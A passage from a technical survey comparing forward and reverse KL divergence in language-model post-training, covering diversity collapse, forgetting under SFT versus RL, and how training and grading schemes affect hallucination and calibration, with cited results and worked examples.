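| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary RL hardly changed the number of distinct answers, so there was little lost diversity to restore. MARA with a forward-KL penalty increased the number, but the increase with a reverse-KL penalty was within the margin of error. In one drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules were not more varied in structure.

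Making every good response equally likely is also a questionable goal for long text. If one clear proof has a probability of 0.5 and a million clumsy ones have a combined probability of 0.01, a model that made them all equally likely would almost never produce the clear proof.

### Can reverse KL miss part of a diverse target?

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that as β shrinks, the reward term in the reverse-KL gradient grows in proportion to 1/β and outweighs the term that preserves the mix of correct answers. In the running example, a policy that always writes A falls short of the best possible J by about 0.41β. At β = 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.0004, which is how much J would drop from one extra wrong answer in 2,500. The exact optimum still has A and B in a ratio of 2 to 1, but noisy training gains almost nothing in J by reaching it.

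The direction of the divergence matters much more if the policy cannot represent the target. Suppose a model knows two methods for solving a type of problem and uses them equally often. The first method succeeds 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. At β = 0.01, almost all attempts in the target distribution are successful, so about 53 percent use the first method and 47 percent use the second.

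Suppose training can change how often the model uses each method, but not how well it carries them out. The forward-KL fit still uses the two methods 53 and 47 percent of the time. Under reverse KL, the best policy is a tilted distribution over methods, with their success rates as rewards. This policy uses the better method e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. Both fits have the same target and the same restriction, so here reverse KL does cause the collapse. But the reverse-KL policy is also right more often, 90 percent of the time compared with 85 percent for the forward-KL policy.

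In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) analyze "strategies", groups of responses that training tends to reinforce together. On MATH-500 problems, these groups largely corresponded to recognizable solution methods. They prove that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy concentrates on that strategy under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, GRPO eventually collapsed with either penalty or no penalty, and accuracy dropped sharply.

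### How training favors common answers

Neither a diverse target nor a flexible policy guarantees a diverse model, because the path of training also matters. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a softmax policy trained only to maximize expected reward. The score of response i rises at the rate p_i a_i, where p_i is its probability and a_i is its reward minus the policy's mean reward. The log-ratio log(p_i/p_j) therefore changes at the rate

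p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

This is why A's probability grows relative to B's in the running example when there is no penalty, even though both earn the same reward. As C disappears, the rewards for A and B barely exceed the mean, so the process slows. With exact gradients, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from about 4 when C's probability is 1 percent to 10 at 0.1 percent and 30 at 0.01 percent. Each tenfold reduction in C's probability takes roughly ten times as long as the previous one.

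Sinha and colleagues are therefore right that maximizing expected reward can lead to collapse even among equally good answers. But they say the ratio grows exponentially, which is true only while the difference between p_i a_i and p_j a_j stays constant. They also argue that KL regularization merely opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning, but the penalty changes the optimum to one that preserves the reference model's ratio.

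Their remedy divides each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the group of samples. In the running example, the policy then settles on (½, ½, 0). On a grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO converged on one of them, while the modified version reached all of them. The method depends on outcomes repeating. If every essay in a group is different, each has the same frequency, so the correction does not change their relative rewards.

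Sampling noise can reduce variety even after the policy has stopped making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small transformer to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training problems, but the number of different paths it found kept falling until only one remained for each problem. Once one correct path has 99 percent of the probability, sampling it again changes little, and the others are sampled too rarely to regain probability.

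This policy gradient rewards every correct path. GRPO's reward gives no learning signal when every response in a group is correct, so this kind of drift should stop for such groups. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a reverse-KL penalty also kept the paths varied but somewhat reduced training accuracy. This matches the Lean results described earlier, in which models trained with GRPO solved more problems within 256 attempts with a strong penalty than without one.

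Longer training can reduce coverage while barely improving accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight samples per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the success rate is 1 in 8, pass@256 is almost exactly 1, so further training cannot improve coverage but still reinforces the most common solutions. They overstate the case by treating every problem with one observed success as saturated. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of being solved at least once in eight samples, and its pass@256 is only 92 percent.

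Their intervention provides stronger support. When training used only problems for which all eight samples failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. Choosing different problems was enough to reverse the effect on coverage, without switching to forward KL.

### Forward-KL penalties and distribution matching

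*The Choice of Divergence* proposes replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to counter the decline in pass@k. Its method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. On prompts that the starting model usually gets right, DPH-RL uses stored answers to penalize departures from that model. On the other prompts, it runs RL without a penalty.

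The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird is the training task, and Spider tests the same skill on different databases.

| Penalty | Bird, one attempt (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, one attempt (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
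| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same coverage, and both did better than no penalty. Forward KL had a clear advantage only on Spider. On mathematics, forward KL's average pass@k was also higher than reverse KL's, by 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4.8 for Llama.

These comparisons change more than the direction of the divergence. With stored answers, the forward-KL penalty has the same gradient as SFT, so it keeps training the policy on correct answers from the starting model (rehearsal). An ordinary reverse-KL penalty uses the policy's current answers, so it provides no rehearsal. In one test of the Jensen–Shannon version, using every prompt for both RL and rehearsal raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6 percent but lowered single-attempt accuracy to 57.4 percent. A fairer test would also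 train the reverse-KL policy on the same stored answers.

In a separate comparison in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), models trained with DPH-RL gave less varied correct answers than their starting models on all six mathematics benchmarks, for both versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct tested.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes its improvement over GRPO to forward KL. On hard combinatorial problems, its measure of solution quality rose from 40.1 to 43.9 percent. But its extra loss is the mean squared difference between the policy's shares and the target's within each group. The paper uses this loss because forward KL can have unstable gradients. Its target also gives equally rewarded responses equal shares, regardless of how common they are under the reference, so the method changes the target, as MARA does.

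Another problem with the explanation of collapse in *Beyond Mode Collapse* is that it assumes ordinary policy-gradient methods target the single highest-reward response, which forward KL would fit just as narrowly. The α-DPG experiment in Lean gives clearer evidence about the effect of the divergence, because the target was held fixed and coverage was still lower when the divergence was close to reverse KL.

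### Narrow data and conventional preferences

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety in meaning the Olmo 3 models' outputs lost at each training stage, averaged over 15 tasks. Think is a reasoning model, Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained with RL directly from the base model. All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
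|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT, which minimizes forward KL, caused the largest loss of diversity in both models that used it, Think and Instruct. Think's demonstrations came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more varied sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so training on the broader data restored some variety.

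RL-Zero's high figure is less impressive because RL did not greatly improve those models on every task. On GSM8K, they answered 49 to 61 percent of questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. RL can also greatly reduce diversity on a particular task, as it did in Instruct's RL stage, which removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. All the diversity figures measure variety in final answers, not in reasoning.

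Too much SFT can make a model's outputs even less diverse. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), extending SFT until the training loss was almost zero reduced token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Pass@1 rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent, while the gap between pass@k and pass@1 shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points.

RL can reduce the diversity of answers more than SFT does. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that both reduced diversity, but RL reduced it much more. The SFT models, which learned from varied outside solutions, solved more problems over repeated attempts than the base model did.

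Human preferences can also make the target narrower. Suppose raters like typical text, so that a response's reward is its quality plus c log π_ref(y). The reward-tilted policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(quality/β).

If c = β, a response that was twice as common as an equally good alternative becomes four times as common.

Optimizing a single reward can also turn a small majority preference into a nearly universal style. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one style to another, and the reference model produces both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The preferred style then has a probability of 60 percent under the target at β = 1, and 98 percent at β = 0.1. A model fit perfectly to the second target with forward KL would produce that style just as often.

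## Why does RL forget less than SFT?

RL forgets less than SFT mainly because it trains on the policy's own responses, which tends to keep the policy close to the starting model. Training on demonstrations can move the policy much further away. The direction of the KL divergence explains little of the difference in forgetting, and lowering SFT's learning rate removes much of it.

A model forgets when training on one task makes it worse at others. Most experiments have found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, contrary to the popular account, in which SFT should forget less because it covers every mode.

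### Measuring forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a given number. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RL used GRPO with rewards of 1 or 0. The table shows the gain and drop for the larger models, in percentage points. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the training task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on the two tasks not used for training, as well as on a set of competition mathematics problems and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

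| Model | Task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 percent to zero after SFT, but was 42.0 percent after RL.

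Chen and colleagues then tested which feature of RL protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not compare each reward with the group's average, usually reduced the gain but left forgetting low.

The source of the responses mattered more. SFT on the starting model's own correct responses (Self-SFT) still caused severe forgetting. But when two Qwen models generated new training responses at the start of each epoch, they matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This method still uses the SFT loss, so a model can retain its old abilities without reverse KL.

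### A simulation with one or two peaks

To explain their results, Chen and colleagues simulated a target with two peaks, an old one with 75 percent of the probability and a new one with 25 percent. They measured how much the policy overlapped with each peak and compared forward and reverse KL once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

A policy with a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, a small difference in the direction the popular account predicts.

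The result changed when the policy had two bell curves, one near the old peak and one some distance from the new peak. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new peak and left the first largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many modes. But reverse KL also damaged the first curve when the second started further from the new peak.

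The two-curve comparison varies more than the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL training used only samples from the new peak. Its learning rate was also 15 times that of reverse KL, because it failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate.

### What the SFT target leaves out

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this simulation into a theory. Let w be the share of the policy's probability on the old behavior. Suppose the policy already models both behaviors perfectly, the two do not overlap, and the SFT data contains only the new one. The forward KL is then

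KL(new || policy) = log[1/(1 − w)].

The forward KL is 1.39 nats when w = 0.75 and reaches zero only when w = 0, so SFT can lower its loss just by taking probability away from the old behavior. The optimum is still w = 0 when the behaviors overlap, so the drop of 0.12 in the simulation would have grown with further training.

For RL, the theory uses a target that keeps a share v of the old behavior:

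KL(policy || mixture) = w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log[(1 − w)/(1 − v)].

This is zero at w = v, so the old behavior keeps its share. Training on the new behavior also barely changes an old component that is already correct, because the effect shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the peaks.

But these two results compare different targets. The table shows the best value of w for all four combinations.

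| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behavior only | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with a share v of old behavior | v | v |

The direction makes no difference to the optimum. SFT loses the old behavior in this theory because its target omits that behavior.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, corrects the SFT target. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behavior, the optimum becomes w = λ. For reverse KL, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes small batches more reliable. If the old behavior has 1 percent of the policy's probability, a batch of 64 samples has a 53 percent chance of containing none of it. Drawing each sample from the old behavior with an extra 10 percent probability cuts this chance to 0.06 percent, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same.

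Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes supplementing the new data with some of the base model's original post-training data and responses written by that model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL constraint on replayed text prevented forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on the same text.

The theory assumes that the RL target retains the old behavior, which is not always true. Suppose the reference policy produces an old behavior 99 percent of the time and a new one 1 percent of the time, and the old behavior earns a reward of 0 while the new one earns 1. At β = 0.05, the reward-tilted policy almost never produces the old behavior. Many old abilities involve prompts outside the new task, and training sets no target for those prompts. These abilities change only because the same weights handle every prompt.

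### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement on the new task that would predict how much a model would forget about other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a separate model to control a simulated robot. Across many hyperparameter settings, RL without a KL penalty gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than SFT did.

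They also built a small network that they could train to convergence. When shown an even digit, it had to name any even digit, and when shown an odd digit, any odd one. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at classifying pictures of clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference || policy) on the new task, where the reference is the starting network. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for KL(policy || reference) and 34 to 58 percent for measures of how far the weights moved. In language models, KL(reference || policy) explained 71 percent.

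Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27 percent of the variation. For example, their 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved 70.6 nats from its starting point during RL on Countdown without forgetting. During Self-SFT on MMLU it moved only 39.3 nats but lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Part of the inconsistency may come from comparing tasks whose responses differ in length.

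The digit experiment also shows that SFT, which minimizes forward KL on demonstrations, can forget very little when its target distribution is suitable. Shenfeld and colleagues drew correct labels from the distribution closest to the starting network's probabilities, and SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL.

Self-SFT seems to contradict this because its target is also the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, but the trained models evidently missed that target. Raising accuracy from 50 to 99 percent while keeping the relative probabilities the same among correct responses and among incorrect ones would give a KL(reference || policy) of only 1.6 nats. On IFEval, the small Llama model reached 52.4 nats with Self-SFT and 2.6 with GRPO. Self-SFT trained on at most five responses per prompt and reused them in the second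 epoch, so the model may have learned their particular wording.

### Why RL stays close

RL trains on the policy's own responses and lowers the probability of bad ones, while SFT does neither. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately on the science questions. A version of RL that learned only from its own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from incorrect responses behaved much like SFT. On-policy samples therefore accounted for the gap between GRPO and SFT.

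In the running example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only C is wrong. Suppose a teacher always writes B. The table gives the first change to each response's score, per unit of learning rate.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| RL without a penalty | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Both methods reduce the probability of the wrong answer, C, by about the same amount, but SFT also moves a lot of probability from A, which is correct, to another correct answer. RL's updates shrink as the policy makes fewer mistakes, whereas SFT continues until A has no probability left. The SFT policy's KL(policy || reference) is then 1.2 nats, although a policy can always answer correctly with a KL of only 0.105 nats.

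Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with 0/1 rewards finds the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(policy || reference). They treat RL as repeating two steps: restricting the current policy to correct responses, which gives the nearest always-correct distribution, and then fitting the policy to that distribution by forward KL. The result holds only if the fits are nearly complete and the family of policies has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

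Ordinary policy gradients take one small step instead of completing each fit, so they can miss the solution closest to the reference. In the running example, A gradually displaces B, and when C has fallen to 1 percent, the policy is 0.11 nats from the reference. The minimum for the same accuracy is 0.07 nats, but the policy that copies the teacher is much farther away than either.

Copying a correct teacher can damage a model's old abilities even if the teacher differs from the model only in style. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several ways, such as "4" or "four". They prove that when SFT trains the classifier to use the teacher's preferred wording on a new task, the change to the shared weights can cause wrong answers on an old one. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so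 it avoids these errors if the starting policy has no preference among correct wordings and the gradients are exact.

A more compatible teacher should therefore cause less forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The Qwen SFT model even beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond, which was outside its training data.

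### SFT with a lower learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated part of Chen and colleagues' experiment with Llama models. They first reproduced the severe forgetting, then cut the learning rate by a factor of 5 or 10 and used smaller batches. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

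| Model and task | SFT, high learning rate | SFT, low learning rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared for the larger model and narrowed greatly for the smaller one, where GRPO still forgot less. GRPO might also improve with tuning, since Joshi and colleagues ran only one configuration of it per setting. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000005 for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the high rate in the table, 0.00005, comes from their released training script.

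Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with SDFT, the self-distillation method described earlier, which applies forward KL to the student's own text. They tuned both methods on Qwen2.5-7B for new learning and retention. The methods performed similarly on science questions and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although high rates still caused severe forgetting. Since both methods use forward KL, the direction of the KL divergence cannot explain SDFT's advantage.

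RL may forget less than SFT partly because it learns more slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

### When RL forgets

RL can cause substantial forgetting when a model learns several unfamiliar tasks in a row. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks, including navigation and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again after the last task. Average accuracy fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent with SFT, and from 59.3 to 48.5 percent with GRPO.

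A KL penalty reduced learning on new tasks without reliably improving final accuracy across model sizes. Luo and colleagues point out that the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task. They prove that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits how much accuracy the model can lose on that task, but a small KL divergence on new prompts guarantees little about accuracy on the old task if the two sets of prompts are very different.

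A model can lose abilities during RL even when it trains on a single fixed set of problems. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B's final success rate on each problem was on average 7.9 points below its previous best with the original order, and 3.6 points below with the shuffled order. Pass@64 was 51.9 percent with the original order and 59.4 percent with the shuffled order.

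The loss, the responses and the hyperparameters were the same, so the order caused the difference. GRPO stops learning from problems that the policy always solves, so later updates can undo what the policy learned from them. Replaying earlier successes reduced this forgetting in both the ordered SFT runs and RL.

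## Does the direction explain hallucination and calibration?

The direction of the divergence explains little about hallucination or calibration. Models learn to guess when their demonstrations always contain an answer, or when their reward gives no credit for abstaining. Both SFT and RL can teach a model to abstain. RL that rewards only correct answers tends to make models overconfident, but adding a reward for calibrated confidence corrects much of that overconfidence without changing the RL method.

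A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident, it is right about 70 percent of the time.

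### Why likelihood training might cause guessing

Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for leaving out a demonstrated response. So when a demonstration contains a fact the model never learned, SFT raises the probability of an answer the model has no basis for. Reverse KL lets the policy leave that answer out and write something safer. If this argument is right, SFT should cause more hallucination than RL.

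Suppose a group of questions has ten possible answers, all equally common, and the model cannot tell which question has which answer, so it must use the same distribution for every question. If an expert always writes the correct answer, the best fit under forward KL gives each answer 10 percent, and the model is wrong 90 percent of the time. Reverse KL is infinite for every policy, but if we make it finite by giving the wrong answers a tiny probability in the target, the best fit is again uniform.

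The two directions give different results if the expert sometimes writes "I don't know". Suppose the target assigns 10 percent probability to that response, 89.9 percent to the correct answer, and 0.1 percent in total to the nine wrong answers. Under forward KL, the model abstains 10 percent of the time and is wrong 81 percent. Under reverse KL, it abstains 97 percent of the time and is wrong only 2.4 percent, because reverse KL favors the one response that is acceptable for every question, as in the earlier distillation example. The argument therefore holds only if the target includes a safe response.

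### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) sorted facts by how reliably a PaLM 2 model could already recall them. It then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on other questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, usually 5 to 10 epochs, and after 50 epochs.

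| Facts used for training | All questions, best stop (%) | All questions, 50 epochs (%) | Well-known facts, best stop (%) | Well-known facts, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely recalled | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never recalled | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. In mixed datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned. Every run minimized forward KL, so the KL direction cannot explain the differences between runs.

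Much of this damage is a form of forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points, but it stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. Adding a forward-KL penalty toward an early checkpoint cut the fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned 93 percent of the unknown facts. Penalties on changes to the weights helped much less.

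They also trained the model on invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers. A million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about those with random identifiers lowered it by about 4. If the errors came only from training the model to answer without knowledge, both sets should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

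These experiments measure errors on questions that the model could once answer. They provide less evidence about whether SFT teaches it to guess when it never knew the answer. The forward-KL penalty worked well, but the experiments did not compare it with a reverse-KL penalty. The self-distillation test by Zhu and colleagues also showed that reverse KL is not an easy remedy when the aim is to teach new facts.

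### Teaching a model to guess or abstain

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a model learns one "blind guess" that minimizes the average loss over the unfamiliar training examples, and falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar. The ten-answer example works the same way.

They first tested this with SFT on Llama 2 7B. When the correct options for unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were always B or C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved toward an even split between B and C. On trivia questions, after SFT with correct answers, the model gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabeled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model abstained on unfamiliar test questions instead. When they assigned the same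 number of these labels at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

They found the same pattern with PPO. A correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also earned −3, and abstained when abstaining earned 0. This is because a random guess among four options earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

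Kang and colleagues produced both guessing and abstention with each training method. They did not fit the same target in both directions, so their results do not rule out a smaller effect of direction. A direct test would fit a single target that allows abstention, compute forward and reverse KL on the same text, and count the false answers.

Later work also reduced hallucination with both SFT and RL. *KARL* (2026) tested R-Tuning, which relabels uncertain training examples with "I don't know" and then runs SFT. Across eight comparisons, R-Tuning models gave false answers 2 to 18 percent of the time and abstained 36 to 88 percent of the time. KARL's own method uses RL with a reward that accounts for the limits of the model's knowledge. Compared with prompting the model to abstain when uncertain, it lowered the rate of false answers by 0.6 to 38.6 percentage points. Accuracy changed by no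 more than 4 points in either direction, so most of the improvement came from abstaining.

RL can also make hallucination worse. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained on the correctness of their final answers tended to make more false statements in their reasoning. It proposes rewarding factual accuracy at each step. *KnowRL* (2025) also adds factual accuracy to the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gives a binary reward based on whether checking the response against retrieved documents finds any error. The last two methods keep a KL penalty toward the reference policy, but the reward, not the penalty, discourages false statements.

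### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two causes, one in pretraining and one in how developers grade models afterwards. Their account of pretraining does involve forward KL. They use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test set is half true statements and half random errors. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least

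2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ.

For birthdays, the middle term is about 0.005, because each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often training text and the model's own text exceed the classifier's threshold. Likelihood training keeps δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. The entropy identity for distillation rests on a similar argument.

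A well-trained base model must therefore make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This estimate builds on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it fits the training text poorly.

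The other cause is the scoring rule, which is unrelated to the divergence. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

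A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again identifies both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation as contributing to hallucination. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, cautions that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The survey of benchmarks shows what developers have an incentive to optimize, and the PPO experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that such a reward can change a model's behavior.

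The ten-answer example shows how grading and direction interact. Suppose the reference policy abstains 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten answers at random. A correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Each question has its own reward-tilted target, but the policy must treat every question alike. The table gives the share of wrong responses under the best fit in each direction.

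| Reward for a wrong answer | β | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% | 36% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| −1 | 0.1 | 90% | under 0.01% |
| −1 | 0.01 | 90% | under 0.01% |

Each target almost always gives the right answer, because the reward identifies it. Minimizing forward KL fits the model to the average of these targets, so the model guesses under either grading scheme. RL minimizes reverse KL, which depends on the average reward for a guess. That average is 0.1 without the deduction and −0.8 with it. Reverse KL lets a model abstain when it does not know a fact, but with a weak penalty the model does so only if abstaining scores higher on average than guessing.

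### Likelihood and honest probabilities

A scoring rule rates a stated probability after the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. If q = 0.6, the loss is 0.673 nats at p = 0.6 and 0.984 at p = 0.9. The difference, 0.311, is the forward KL between the true and stated probabilities.

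Reverse KL to a target of (0.6, 0.4) is also lowest at 0.6, but RL with a reward for correctness has a different target.

In this example, the model cannot tell a group of questions apart. The correct answer is A for 60 percent of them and B for the rest, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.6. The table shows the probability the model gives A after different kinds of training.

| Training | Probability of A | Accuracy |
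|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 0.60 | 52% |
| RL with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 58% |
| RL with a KL penalty, β = 0.01 | nearly 1 | 60% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, one round | 0.69 | 54% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, ten rounds | 0.99 | 60% |

Across the group, A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.4. The tilted target therefore gives A odds of 1.5 × exp(0.2/β), which at β = 0.1 is about 11 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. RL makes the model overconfident because always choosing the likelier answer earns more reward than choosing it 60 percent of the time. Fitting the same target by forward KL would give the same probability.

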